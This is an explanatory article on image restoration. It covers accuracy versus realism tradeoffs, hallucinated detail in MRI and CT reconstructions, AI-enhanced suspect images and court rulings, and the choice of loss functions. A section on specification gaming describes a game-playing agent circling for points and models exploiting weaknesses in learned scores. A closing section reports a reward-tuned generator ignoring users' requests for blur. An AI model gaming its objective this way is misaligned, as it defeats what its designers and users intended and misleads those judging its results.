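PMRF had the best PSNR and FID of all eleven systems. Since it beat most competitors on both accuracy and realism, those competitors can't have been on the tradeoff curve.

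Because these systems differ in architecture and training, Ohayon and colleagues also trained PMRF and three similar methods with the same architecture and settings on tasks such as super-resolution, inpainting and colouring. Two of the alternatives started from pure noise and aimed to sample from the conditional distribution. The third started from the damaged image. PMRF had a lower pixel error than the others on most tasks without losing realism. For removing noise, starting from the damaged image worked about as well as PMRF.

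Real damaged photographs have no undamaged original to compare a restoration with. Ohayon and colleagues could still rank methods by their distance from an estimate of the conditional mean, because squared error splits into that distance, squared, and a minimum error that no method can avoid. PMRF came closest to the estimate on four collections of real photographs, with realism similar to that of the best competitors. The ranking could be wrong if the network estimates the mean poorly.

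### Letting the user choose

PMRF is designed for the fully realistic end of the curve. *Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026) describes a single network that lets users choose a balance between accuracy and realism after training.

The method uses a flow map, a relative of diffusion designed to generate images in few steps. Let time run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. An ordinary flow model predicts the direction in which the noisy image $x_s$ should move at its current time $s$. A flow map predicts the average direction $v$ along the path from $s$ to some later time $t$, which Zilberstein and colleagues call the lookahead. Following this direction for all of the remaining time gives an estimate of the clean image:

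$$\hat{x} = x_s + (1-s)\,v(x_s,s,t) .$$

If $t$ equals $s$, the estimate is the conditional mean. If $t$ is 1, the estimate is the end of the path, which should be a sharp image. Values of $t$ between $s$ and 1 give intermediate results.

For the bell-curve signal with noise of equal size, which corresponds to $s = 0.5$, one can calculate the effect exactly:

| Lookahead $t$ | Spread of the outputs (true value 1) | Expected squared error |
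|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

Each row lies exactly on the curve of Freirich and colleagues. Zilberstein and colleagues proved this for signals that follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Photographs don't fit that description, because broad shapes vary much more than fine details.

In tests on photographs, a longer lookahead still made the results more realistic but less accurate. To repair other kinds of damage, the program alternates between adjusting the picture to match the damaged input and removing noise with the flow map. Both settings in the table use the same trained network.

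| Task | PSNR, shortest lookahead (dB) | PSNR, longest (dB) | FID, shortest | FID, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces, 90% of pixels missing | 27.29 | 26.03 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Human faces, motion blur | 29.79 | 29.42 | 53.7 | 52.6 |
| Animal faces, 90% of pixels missing | 24.99 | 23.23 | 13.5 | 9.1 |
| Animal faces, motion blur | 25.40 | 23.31 | 20.4 | 14.0 |

FID barely changed on human faces, so by that measure users gain little control there. When a large square was missing from the image, realism did not improve steadily as the lookahead increased. Other methods also produced more realistic images on some tasks, including super-resolution. Training the flow map took about 10 days on eight processors, compared with 4 days for an ordinary flow model, and the largest images were 256 pixels wide.

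### Do the realism scores match what people see?

The theorem is about distributions of whole images, which nobody can measure directly. Ohayon and colleagues think the ideal test of realism is to ask people to tell real images from restored ones, but they consider this too expensive to do while developing a model. Researchers therefore rely on automatic scores, which often disagree.

In the face comparison, the first version of VQFR was the best of the eleven systems by NIQE but only fifth by FID. The second version was third by NIQE and eighth by FID. Blau and Michaeli found similar disagreements when they replaced NIQE with three other automatic scores. The network of Johnson and colleagues had such a poor NIQE score that it fell outside the plots, but it did better on other scores. Blau and Michaeli suspect that the scores differ in their sensitivity to the faint cross-hatch pattern in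 its images. They also warn that automatic scores can be inaccurate for some tasks, such as removing heavy blur, and recommend using human ratings or a trained discriminator for those tasks.

FID and NIQE also measure different things. FID compares groups of pictures, so it can detect that a method produces too little variety. NIQE rates one picture at a time, so it can't detect this, and neither can a person who sees a single restored photograph.

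People also notice less than the ideal observer in the theory, who detects every difference between the distributions of restored and real images. A restored picture may differ from real ones in ways that no viewer would see. When the input leaves little uncertainty, as with very light noise, even the conditional mean might pass for a real photograph. The mathematical tradeoff would still exist, but viewers would see no loss of realism in the most accurate picture.

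## When invented detail does more harm than blur

A realistic picture may contain false details, and realism scores don't penalize them. False details hardly matter in a holiday photograph, but people act on the details in a medical scan or a picture of a suspect.

Suppose a scan leaves a one-in-ten chance that a thin bright vessel crosses a dark region. The conditional mean shows the vessel at a tenth of its brightness. A network that draws samples shows it at full brightness in one picture out of ten and omits it from the other nine. Each of those pictures looks like a finished scan, so a doctor who sees only one can't tell that the measurements didn't settle whether the vessel is there. Researchers call false details in such pictures hallucinations, which *HalluGen* (2025) defines as visually plausible but incorrect content.

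Blur is an imperfect warning, though. A pixel may be grey in the mean image because it is certainly grey, or because it is equally likely to be black or white. The vessel may also be too faint to notice at a tenth of its brightness.

### Why more realism means more uncertainty

Greater realism costs accuracy, as Blau and Michaeli proved. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, proved a related result about uncertainty, by which they mean how widely the error is spread once the input is known. For a true image $X$ with $d$ pixel values and an input $Y$, they define the inherent uncertainty of the task as

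$$N(X \mid Y) = \frac{1}{2\pi e}\, e^{\frac{2}{d} h(X \mid Y)} .$$

Here $h$ is the entropy, which is larger when the probability is spread over more possible images. For a single value that follows a bell curve, $N$ is the variance.

If the output $\hat{X}$ is a fixed function of the input, the error for a given input is a constant minus the true image. A constant doesn't change the spread, so the uncertainty equals $N(X \mid Y)$. A fully realistic output is instead a random draw from the conditional distribution, independent of the true image. The error then has two independent sources of variation, and a standard inequality for entropy gives

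$$N(\hat{X}-X \mid Y) \;\ge\; N(\hat{X} \mid Y) + N(X \mid Y) = 2N(X \mid Y) .$$

Full realism therefore at least doubles the uncertainty. For a pixel whose possible values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, it exactly doubles the variance of the error:

| Output | Standard deviation of the output | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 0 | 10 |
| Mean plus half-strength variation | 5 | 11.2 |
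| Sample | 10 | 14.1 |

This theorem uses a stricter definition of realism than Blau and Michaeli's. It requires the outputs for each input to have the right distribution, so always choosing the more probable colour does not count as fully realistic, even if the colours have the right distribution across all inputs.

The theorem also explains less about hallucination than the paper's title suggests. It shows what random guessing adds to the error, but an output can be wrong without being random. A program that returned the same stranger's face for every input would have no more uncertainty than the conditional mean, because its output never varies.

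Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues tested super-resolution and inpainting methods and found none that combined low uncertainty with high realism scores. But the entropy of real images is too hard to estimate, so they measured uncertainty with an upper bound on entropy, computed from the covariance of the errors. That bound is closely related to squared error, so it isn't surprising that it rose and fell with distortion.

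### Where the conditional mean is the right answer

Besides having the lowest expected squared error, the conditional mean is the right image for measuring any quantity that is a weighted sum of pixels, such as the total radiation from a region. If $a_i$ are the weights and $m_i$ the pixels of the conditional mean, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i a_i x_i \,\Big|\, y\Big] = \sum_i a_i m_i ,$$

so summing over the blurry image gives the expected total. *Radiological mapping and uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses the mean in this way to map the intensity of radiation, with a second map that gives a 68 percent interval for each pixel.

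Measurements that apply a threshold need more care. Suppose a bright spot covers 10 pixels with probability 0.6 and 30 pixels with probability 0.4, so its expected area is 18 pixels. In the mean image, 10 pixels have a brightness of 1 and the next 20 have a brightness of 0.4. These values add up to the correct 18, but a program that measures the spot by counting pixels brighter than 0.5 gets only 10. To estimate the expected area with such a program, one should run it on many sampled images and average the results.

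### Tumours added and removed

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* how a realism loss can change a diagnosis. They trained networks to turn one type of MRI scan (FLAIR) into another (T1), using 1,700 synthetic brain images, half with tumours and half without, and set aside 300 for testing. They trained 33 models, one for each combination of three kinds of loss and eleven shares of tumour images among the training targets, from 0 to 100 percent.

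The most dramatic changes came from CycleGAN, an adversarial method that learns from unpaired images. It removed tumours when its target images were all healthy and added them when the target images all had tumours. The loss rewards this because a discriminator whose real examples are all healthy can treat any tumour as a sign of a fake. A conditional adversarial network like pix2pix, trained on matching pairs, gave steadier results, but its pixel errors still varied with the share of tumours. A model trained with absolute error alone was the least affected, and failed mainly when the training images contained no tumours.

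The experiment exaggerates the danger on purpose. Few hospitals would train a network only on scans that show tumours. The experiment also used a classifier that was right only 80 percent of the time in place of a doctor, and CycleGAN differed from the other networks in training on unpaired data as well as in its loss. But the mechanism doesn't depend on these choices. A loss that compares groups of images rewards a network for producing tumours as often as they appear in the training set, whether or not the patient has one.

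### False vessels without a realism loss

An MRI scanner records an image as a series of spatial frequencies, and recording fewer of them shortens the scan. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, teams reconstructed brain scans from a quarter or an eighth of the data. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes 19 entries from eight groups. Six radiologists compared the three entries with the best structural similarity (SSIM) in each of three tracks with the full scans, using six cases per track.

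The radiologists found false structures in some of the networks' images. One network added a false vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and a third added a false groove or vessel on the brain's surface. Some networks made an abnormality look normal. These images all had high SSIM scores, even though SSIM otherwise matched the radiologists' ratings fairly well. In 16 of 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the best rating from the radiologists.

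None of the five finalist teams reported using an adversarial loss. They trained on SSIM, or on a mixture of a related score and absolute error. Training for realism is therefore not the only cause of invented structure. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the missing measurements. The paper proves that a method can wrongly add a detail only if that detail would barely change the measurements. It also proves that some small false details are inevitable if a method responds too little to changes in its input, or if it returns too narrow a range of the images that fit the measurements.

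In a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial program for accelerated MRI, image quality was good or fair in 94.5 percent of cases, but 84.8 percent of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. In two patients, some of these artefacts looked like possible disease, but other scans showed no lesion there.

Common accuracy scores are too coarse to reveal such errors. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate that erasing a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres would change the PSNR of a whole brain scan by only about 0.03 dB. They reviewed 263 studies and found only 18 that recorded both an accuracy score and a reader's assessment of the same images. They counted mainly from titles and abstracts, so the true number may be higher.

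Smoothing can hide disease too. At eightfold acceleration, the fastMRI finalists' reconstructions blurred fine detail, and several radiologists said they wouldn't accept any of the images. *One Step Is Optimal* (2026) tested noise removal on low-dose CT scans with artificial lesions, using a mathematical model of a reader to measure how detectable the lesions were. For lesions with a contrast of 160 Hounsfield units (the CT scale of X-ray density), noise removal lowered detectability in all 27 runs. The noisy scans were already nearly as good as full-dose scans for this task, so noise removal had little room to improve detection.

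### Recent tests of diffusion in medicine

Diffusion models have done well in some tests with radiologists. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026), two neuroradiologists rated standard scans and diffusion reconstructions made from half the data (twofold acceleration), without knowing which was which. The first rated scans from 80 patients and gave both types almost the same scores for how clearly they showed brain structures, such as 4.8 and 4.9 for grey matter. The second rated scans from 21 patients and found a significant difference only in noise, where the standard scans did better. However, twofold acceleration requires much less guesswork than eightfold, and a high clarity score doesn't prove that every detail is true.

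A larger study suggests that the risk grows with acceleration. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, eight readers looked for significant cancers in 120 cases. They performed worse at sixfold acceleration than with full scans, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The study concerns AI reconstruction in general, so it isn't direct evidence about diffusion.

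*Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS* (2025) compared a diffusion method with the adversarial network ESRGAN on scans from weak MRI magnets. ESRGAN added false structures to a real scan, while the diffusion method added no visible ones. Because standard scores may miss such errors, the study also compared the volumes of brain tissues.

Experts can't be relied on to notice invented detail by eye. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, 16 radiologists each rated the realness of 180 brain images, 30 of them real and the rest from AI methods. The real images scored only marginally higher.

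Published accuracy scores may also be computed on a different image from the one a doctor would see. *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Approximate Posterior Sampling for Sparse-View and Limited-Angle CT* (2026) computes PSNR and SSIM on the average of its samples, which would usually score higher than a single sharp sample.

### Faces

*PULSE* enlarges a photograph of a face by searching a face generator's outputs for one that matches the photograph when shrunk. In 2020, it turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into the face of a white man.

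One possible cause is the set of photographs used to train the generator. If few of them showed Black people, the search would have few suitable faces to find. Another is the search itself, which returns a single face and may favour the most typical ones. Suppose 80 percent of the faces that fit an input are white. Random sampling would return a white face 80 percent of the time, but always choosing the more probable group would return one every time. Both causes could have contributed, and one picture isn't enough to tell how much each did. More balanced training data would make the guesses fairer, but it wouldn't restore the identity that pixelation had removed.

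People have since used general chatbots to sharpen pictures of suspects. After someone shot the activist Charlie Kirk in Utah in September 2025, users asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to improve the FBI's grainy images. PolitiFact found that Grok had replaced a flag and what appeared to be an eagle on the suspect's shirt with random shapes, and in one version had made him look like Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. A Utah sheriff's office shared one of the enhanced images, calling it "much clearer" than the others, and later edited its post to say the image appeared to be AI-enhanced. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced how another AI image of the alleged shooter fed conspiracy theories. According to the newsletter *Computer, Enhance*, people took the difference between the invented faces and the real one as evidence that something was wrong with the arrest.

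In January 2026, an enhanced still from a real video of the shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis spread widely. Full Fact pointed out in *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) that a federal agent's head and hands were missing and that a leg had merged with a gun. In August, sharp images of a man suspected of an assault in Warsaw circulated as real. Malashenko (2026) noted in *Fact Check* that they couldn't be screenshots because the actual recording was of much lower quality.

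These cases are weak evidence about any particular loss function, because a chatbot that edits images doesn't have to keep to its input as a restoration network does. But they show how readily people, including police, mistake a sharp guess for a better record. Obvious faults, like a missing head, are less dangerous than subtle ones. In a report by Voice Media Group (2025) on AI-generated police sketches in Arizona, a critic named Wessler argued that people will notice an image that is far off, but not six subtle differences that add up to another person.

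### The enhanced video in Washington v. Puloka

A court in Washington State faced this problem in 2024. The defendant was accused of shooting five people outside a Seattle bar, killing three. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, he said he had tried to calm the situation and fired in self-defence. To support this, his lawyers offered a bystander's phone video that an expert had enhanced with AI.

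The software came from Topaz Labs and is popular with filmmakers, but the judge, Leroy McCullough, held that their approval didn't count. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that the test was whether forensic video analysts accepted the method, and they had not. McCullough excluded the video on 29 March. Bloomberg Law reports that he did so because nobody had validated the model or reviewed it independently, and because its methods for altering pixels were opaque. According to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, he also found that the video didn't faithfully show what had happened, but showed what the model had determined should be there.

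The ruling comes from a trial court and concerns one program, so it doesn't ban enhancement in general. *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the decision but expect courts to allow similar technology eventually, as more experts accept it.

### Showing what the model doesn't know

One proposal is to show several samples instead of one. If a vessel appears in some samples but not others, the reader knows that the measurements didn't determine whether it exists. But a handful may not be enough, because all of them could omit the vessel. The table gives the probability of this for the vessel with a one-in-ten chance of being present.

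| Number of samples | Chance that none shows the vessel |
|---|---|
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

A computer can count storms in 50 weather forecasts, but a radiologist has little time to compare 50 versions of every scan.

An uncertainty map is one extra image that usually shows each pixel's variance across the samples. *High Volume Rate 3D Ultrasound Reconstruction with Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a heat map of this kind and a composite image that takes each pixel from a randomly chosen sample. The composite looks normal where the samples agree and grainy where they differ, so viewers can see the uncertainty in the image itself.

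Uncertainty maps can flag invented detail. In an MRI example from *QUTCC* (2025), two methods invented the same kind of false feature, and both marked the area as highly uncertain. In *Trustworthy MRI Reconstruction via Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Sparsity Prior Models* (2026), the maps correlated with the actual errors. However, like pointwise CRPS, a map that treats pixels separately doesn't show how they depend on each other. It can look the same whether there must be exactly one vessel, in one of three places, or there could be none or three.

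A simpler display puts the conditional mean beside one sample. The sample shows what a plausible image looks like, and the mean shows how much of it the measurements support. A vessel that is bright in the sample but barely visible in the mean is probably a guess. *prNet* (2025), which reconstructs images from measurements of light intensity, similarly pairs the mean with an uncertainty map. For routine use, showing the mean and one sample seems most convenient, with the map or more samples available for doubtful areas. Only tests with readers could show whether this leads to better diagnoses, and Mai and colleagues found reader assessments in just 11.3 percent of the studies of generative methods.

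All these displays depend on the model's estimate of what is possible. *Bayesian Joint Reconstruction and Uncertainty Quantification for Limited-Data Multi-Contrast X-Ray CT* (2026) states that its map is valid only given the assumed physics, noise and prior knowledge about images. Iagaru and colleagues warn that a generative model can therefore assign high confidence to a hallucination. If a network has learned only from healthy brains, its samples, map and mean may all show no sign of a tumour that is present.

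Detecting that kind of error takes further measurements. *Deeper, Sharper, Faster* (2024) describes a network that restores images of galaxies. Some of the restored images contained bright points that were missing from much longer observations of the same sky. The original images were slightly brighter at those places, perhaps because of noise, faulty pixels or cosmic rays, and the network had turned these faint spots into what looked like stars.

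## What the case teaches about choosing an objective

Isola and colleagues compared designing a loss function to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, got his wish, and could no longer eat. A designer who trains a network to minimize the squared distance to the true picture also gets what they asked for, which is usually a blurry average. Isola and colleagues said that finding losses that make a network do what its designers really want is an open problem and generally takes expert knowledge. They hoped to avoid this problem by stating only a broad goal, such as pictures that nobody can tell from real ones, and letting a discriminator learn the loss from examples. The broad goal still had to be set up carefully, because a discriminator that never saw the street layout rewarded any realistic street, even one that didn't match the layout.

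### Where the mistake lay

When a network's output disappoints, the objective may be at fault, as Midas's wish was, but the fault can also lie elsewhere. It therefore helps to distinguish four things.

| | Super-resolution with squared error |
|---|---|
| What the designer wants | A sharp, believable picture that is true to the original |
| The loss | Mean squared error |
| The output with the lowest expected loss | The conditional mean, usually blurry |
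| What the trained network produces | A picture close to the conditional mean |

If a network falls well short of the lowest possible loss, more data, longer training or a better architecture should help. Mathieu and colleagues' video predictor fell short in this way. But Xie and colleagues' super-resolution network came close to their estimate of the conditional mean, so it did roughly what its loss rewarded. The mistake was in the choice of loss, which is the step from the first row of the table to the second. The third row follows from the second by a few lines of algebra.

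*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of success. Internal alignment means that the trained model does as well as possible on its loss. External alignment means that the finished system, including any adjustment of the model's output, does as well as possible by the standards of the people who use it. A squared-error network can have nearly perfect internal alignment and still produce images that its users find too blurry. Better training only brings its output closer to the average of the plausible images, and that average is itself blurry.

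### A choice that nobody had to make

Few people deliberately chose the average as the best picture. Squared error was the default loss, and PSNR, the usual benchmark score, measures the same quantity. A benchmark normally provides a separate check on the loss, but here a network that did well on one would almost always do well on the other. Networks could therefore set records without anyone having to ask what the score measured. The fault became clear once Ledig and colleagues asked people to rate pictures.

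Squared error is a default in other fields as well. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, counted the papers that scored forecasts in the 2008 volumes of leading journals. Squared error was used in 58 of 63 papers in *Monthly Weather Review* and in all 19 in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Meteorological Society*. In three surveys of businesses published between 1995 and 2007, 44 to 52 percent of respondents used absolute percentage error, while only 6 to 10 percent used squared error. The difference is partly justified, because firms mostly forecast sales and costs, which are never negative. But it seems unlikely that nearly every meteorologist compared the options and independently chose squared error.

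Squared error was chosen without discussion, though the relevant facts were already known. The theorem about the conditional mean is old, and Wang and Bovik had warned about squared error years before anyone trained SRResNet. But nothing had required anyone to apply the theorem to the task at hand.

### What "best" means in a best forecast

Gneiting's paper is about forecasts that give a single value, such as tomorrow's price or temperature. People often ask a forecaster for a "best prediction" without defining "best", then score the answer with whatever measure is customary. Gneiting argues that this procedure is not meaningful and demonstrates this with a simulation.

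Three forecasters predict a simulated asset price that is volatile and averages about 1 over the long run. The statistician knows exactly how the simulation works and always forecasts the next day's mean price. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The table gives their average scores over 100,000 days, where lower is better. Percentage error divides the size of the error by the true value, and relative error divides it by the forecast.

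| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician who knows the score | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing, beats the statistician on absolute and percentage error, and the optimist beats her on relative error. She loses because she reports the mean, which is the best forecast only for squared error. In the last row, she has the same knowledge but learns in advance which score will apply. She then reports the median for absolute error, which is 0.455 times the mean, and 2.366 times the mean for relative error. She reports almost zero for percentage error because that forecast is always wrong by about 100 percent, whereas a larger one can be wrong by a factor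 of thousands when the price turns out tiny.

Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a single forecast must either announce the score beforehand, or ask for a particular statistic, such as the mean or the median, and use a score that suits it. A score suits a statistic if reporting that statistic gives the lowest expected score, whatever the distribution.

More than one score can suit the same statistic. Under mild conditions, the scores that suit the mean all have the form

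$$\varphi(x) - \varphi(\hat{x}) - \varphi'(\hat{x})\,(x-\hat{x}),$$

where $x$ is the true value, $\hat{x}$ the forecast and $\varphi$ a convex function. Choosing $\varphi(x) = x^2$ gives squared error. Choosing $\varphi(x) = x\log x + (1-x)\log(1-x)$ gives cross-entropy, a common loss for yes-or-no questions, which is $-\log\hat{x}$ for a white pixel and $-\log(1-\hat{x})$ for a black one. If the two colours are equally likely, the expected cross-entropy is lowest at $\hat{x} = 0.5$, which is grey again. Someone who switched from squared error to cross-entropy in the hope of sharper pictures would have a new formula with the same idea of the best output.

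For some statistics, no score for single forecasts rewards reporting the correct value. Gneiting's example is conditional value-at-risk, which banks use to describe their average financial loss in the worst cases. So even a designer who knows which statistic they want may be unable to get it by choosing a loss function of this kind.

"Restore this photograph" is a request for a best prediction with no definition of "best". The answer could be the conditional mean, the most probable picture or a random sample, and these can look very different. The PSNR benchmarks specified their score, so they met Gneiting's condition, and SRResNet's output was nearly optimal under that score. Meeting the condition makes the task meaningful, but it doesn't ensure that anyone wanted the images that scored best.

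### Is this specification gaming?

AI researchers call it specification gaming when a system satisfies its literal objective without achieving the result its designers intended. In a typical example, a program playing a racing game earns points by driving in circles and never finishes the race.

Blur fits this definition because the network gets an excellent score without producing what its designers wanted, and they can't tell this from the score.

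Calling this "gaming" is misleading, though, because the networks didn't find a loophole. The best output under squared error is the conditional mean, which anyone can work out before training begins, and every sufficiently capable network ends up near it. Stronger optimization also has a different effect. In the racing game, a better player circles more efficiently and moves further from what the designers wanted. Better squared-error networks produced pictures that people liked slightly more, up to SRResNet, after which there was little left to gain. The conditional mean falls short of what people want, but it is usually better than a poor approximation to it.

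Some remedies for blur look more like gaming than blur itself does. When researchers used an adversarial or feature loss alone, training led models to exploit weaknesses in a learned score, and nobody could have derived the exact results beforehand. It seems clearer to call blur the result of a misspecified objective and to keep "gaming" for cases like these.

### When the output steers a car

A blurry picture does no harm until someone relies on it, but squared-error training is more dangerous when a machine acts directly on the model's output.

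Henning, in *Why an MSE Loss Might Make Your Self-Driving Car Crash* (2025), recalls noticing that almost everyone who trained networks to predict steering angles used mean squared error. These networks learn to predict a human driver's steering angle from a front-camera image. Suppose a lane splits in two, and half of the drivers steer 10 degrees to the left and half 10 degrees to the right. Predicting either angle gives an expected squared error of 200, while predicting straight ahead gives only 100. The network therefore learns to drive between the lanes, which no driver in the training data did.

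This failure may not be noticeable in the average score. If such a split appears in one camera image out of a thousand, and the network is perfect on the rest, its mean squared error is 0.1, the same as if it were off by about a third of a degree in every image.

Henning was drawing on a study he had co-authored, *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2021), which compared several models on an artificial problem with two possible outcomes. One model predicted a bell curve of fixed width, which amounts to training on squared error. It found the mean correctly, but because the width was arbitrary, it could assign high probability to an outcome that never occurs. A model that also predicted the width still centred its curve between the two outcomes, but the curve was wide, indicating high uncertainty. A normalizing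 flow, a network that can represent distributions of almost any shape, reproduced both outcomes. Its samples were usable predictions, and another program could detect the two options and choose between them.

Another experiment used a common check on a model's confidence, which compares the predictions of many sets of weights that fit the data. On familiar inputs the predictions hardly differed, because the data determine the mean very well and so the models agreed on it. A user could take that agreement as a sign of safety.

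The lane split in their paper is an illustration rather than a road test. The flow model also needs more memory and computing time, and probably more data. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) describes a simpler alternative, which treats steering as a choice among classes of angles instead of predicting a number. A network can then assign high probability to left and right and almost none to straight on.

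Sampling alone would not be enough, though. A car adjusts its steering many times a second. If it drew left or right afresh each time, the turns would cancel and it would again go roughly straight. The choices have to be consistent over time, much as the pixels of a stripe have to be consistent across the image. Once the car has turned slightly left, the camera image may make a left turn more probable and so keep the car turning that way, but only if the training data contain such images. Cervera and colleagues raise a similar concern about robot arms, whose joints have to move together.

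Henning acknowledges that a real self-driving car wouldn't rely on a single predicted angle. Navigation, lane detection and route planning reduce the risk, but he thinks they leave the root cause in place. This is too strong, because a more informative input can remove some of the ambiguity without changing the loss. If the network receives the planned route as an input, only one direction at the split is sensible, and the average over drivers who took that route is a proper turn. The route doesn't help with choices it leaves open, such as which side to pass an obstacle on.

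### Putting the user's wishes into the loss

Putting what you want into the loss can backfire, even though it is the obvious lesson of blurry images. Autor and colleagues found this when they tested a version of that approach.

Their main example is a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case is much worse than raising a false alarm, and they suppose it is 99 times as bad. Engineers often handle this by giving errors on pneumonia cases 99 times the weight during training. The alternative is to train with equal weights, so that the network learns ordinary probabilities, and adjust them afterwards. If the network gives pneumonia a probability $q$, the adjusted prediction is

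$$\frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)} .$$

If the true probability $q$ is known, this prediction also minimizes the weighted loss, so in theory both methods give the same prediction.

In practice they did not. Autor and colleagues trained each version five times and scored both by the weighted loss, which weighted training tries to minimize. They repeated this for three other X-ray findings and two image-recognition tasks, each time giving one class 99 times the weight of the others.

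| Class with the extra weight | Weighted training | Equal weights, adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

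For every condition except infiltration, even the worst of the five adjusted runs beat the best weighted run. The effect on actual decisions was smaller. A measure of the final classifications' usefulness rose by 5.8 percent for pneumonia but did not rise for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

Autor and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between what a network learns from an image and what it then predicts. The weights give it the right incentive for predicting but can weaken its incentive to learn.

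| Probability of pneumonia | Best prediction, equal weights | Best prediction, weights of 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% |

With the heavy weights, the network lowers its loss by predicting pneumonia for almost anyone with a moderate risk, so learning more about these patients hardly changes its output. Suppose half of a group has pneumonia, and the network could learto divide the group into patients with a 90 percent risk and a 10 percent risk. With equal weights of 1, this lowers the cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.33. With weights of 1.98 for patients with pneumonia and 0.02 for the others, which have the same average and a ratio of 99 to 1, it lowers the loss from 0.056 to 0.039. This improvement is about a twentieth as large, so the gradient signal for learning the difference is much weaker.

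The measurements are more convincing than the explanation. Autor and colleagues concede that the weights strengthen the incentive to learn where probabilities are extreme, and only 0.3 percent of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, so many of the relevant probabilities must have been very low. The study is also a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers only classification in two image collections. The user's wishes still appear to matter, since weighted training did significantly better than equal weights with no adjustment.

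Choosing an objective includes deciding when to apply users' preferences, and some of the best remedies for blur leave this until after training. A weather network trained on CRPS learns how likely a storm is, and each user then decides how much risk to accept. The flow-map method of Zilberstein and colleagues lets users choose between accuracy and realism after training. But this works only if training preserves the information needed for the later choice. A 70 percent chance of pneumonia is enough to work out the best decision, however one weighs the possible errors. A model that averages the possible stripes into a grey patch has discarded the information needed to recover them.

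### A learned idea of a good picture

A loss can also be learned from people's preferences, as a discriminator learns what looks real. Many developers of image generators now use a reward model, a network trained on human choices between pictures to predict which one people would prefer. They train the generator further to score higher on this model. This seems to bring the objective closer to what the designer wants, since people prefer sharp, attractive pictures, but the reward model still defines one idea of the best picture, and not every user shares it.

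In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested how image generators respond to requests for effects that people usually dislike, such as blur, darkness or clashing colours. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to ask for such effects. Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten version, and the reward model HPSv3 scored both against the original caption. If a generator follows the rewritten request, the second picture should look much less conventional and score much lower than the first.

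| Generator | Score with the rewritten caption | Change from the original caption |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 9.1 | −3.2 |
| DanceFlux | 12.8 | −1.1 |
| Flux Krea | 7.7 | −4.4 |
| Nano Banana | 2.7 | −9.4 |

DanceFlux is a version of Flux Dev trained further on an earlier reward model and a measure of how well the picture matches the caption. Its score barely fell. A language model acting as judge found that in about 64 percent of cases, the rewritten caption brought DanceFlux's picture no closer to the requested effect. On a poster about the same work, Guo, Qian and colleagues show requests for a blurry cat and for a skier in heavy blur. Google's Nano Banana produced the blur, while DanceFlux returned polished pictures. This reverses the original problem, in which people wanted sharp pictures and got blur.

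The generator did what it was trained to do, and the reward models have the same bias. Given both pictures and the rewritten caption, HPSv3 picked the better match only 38 percent of the time. BLIP, an older network trained to match pictures with captions, picked it 97 percent of the time, so difficult captions don't explain HPSv3's errors. HPSv3 scores pictures on a scale from roughly 0 to 15, and it gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.2. Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as motion blur and grain, and compared each one with a clean generated picture of the same subject. Even when HPSv3's input specified the intended effect, it scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, and about 8 points higher when the intended effect was blur.

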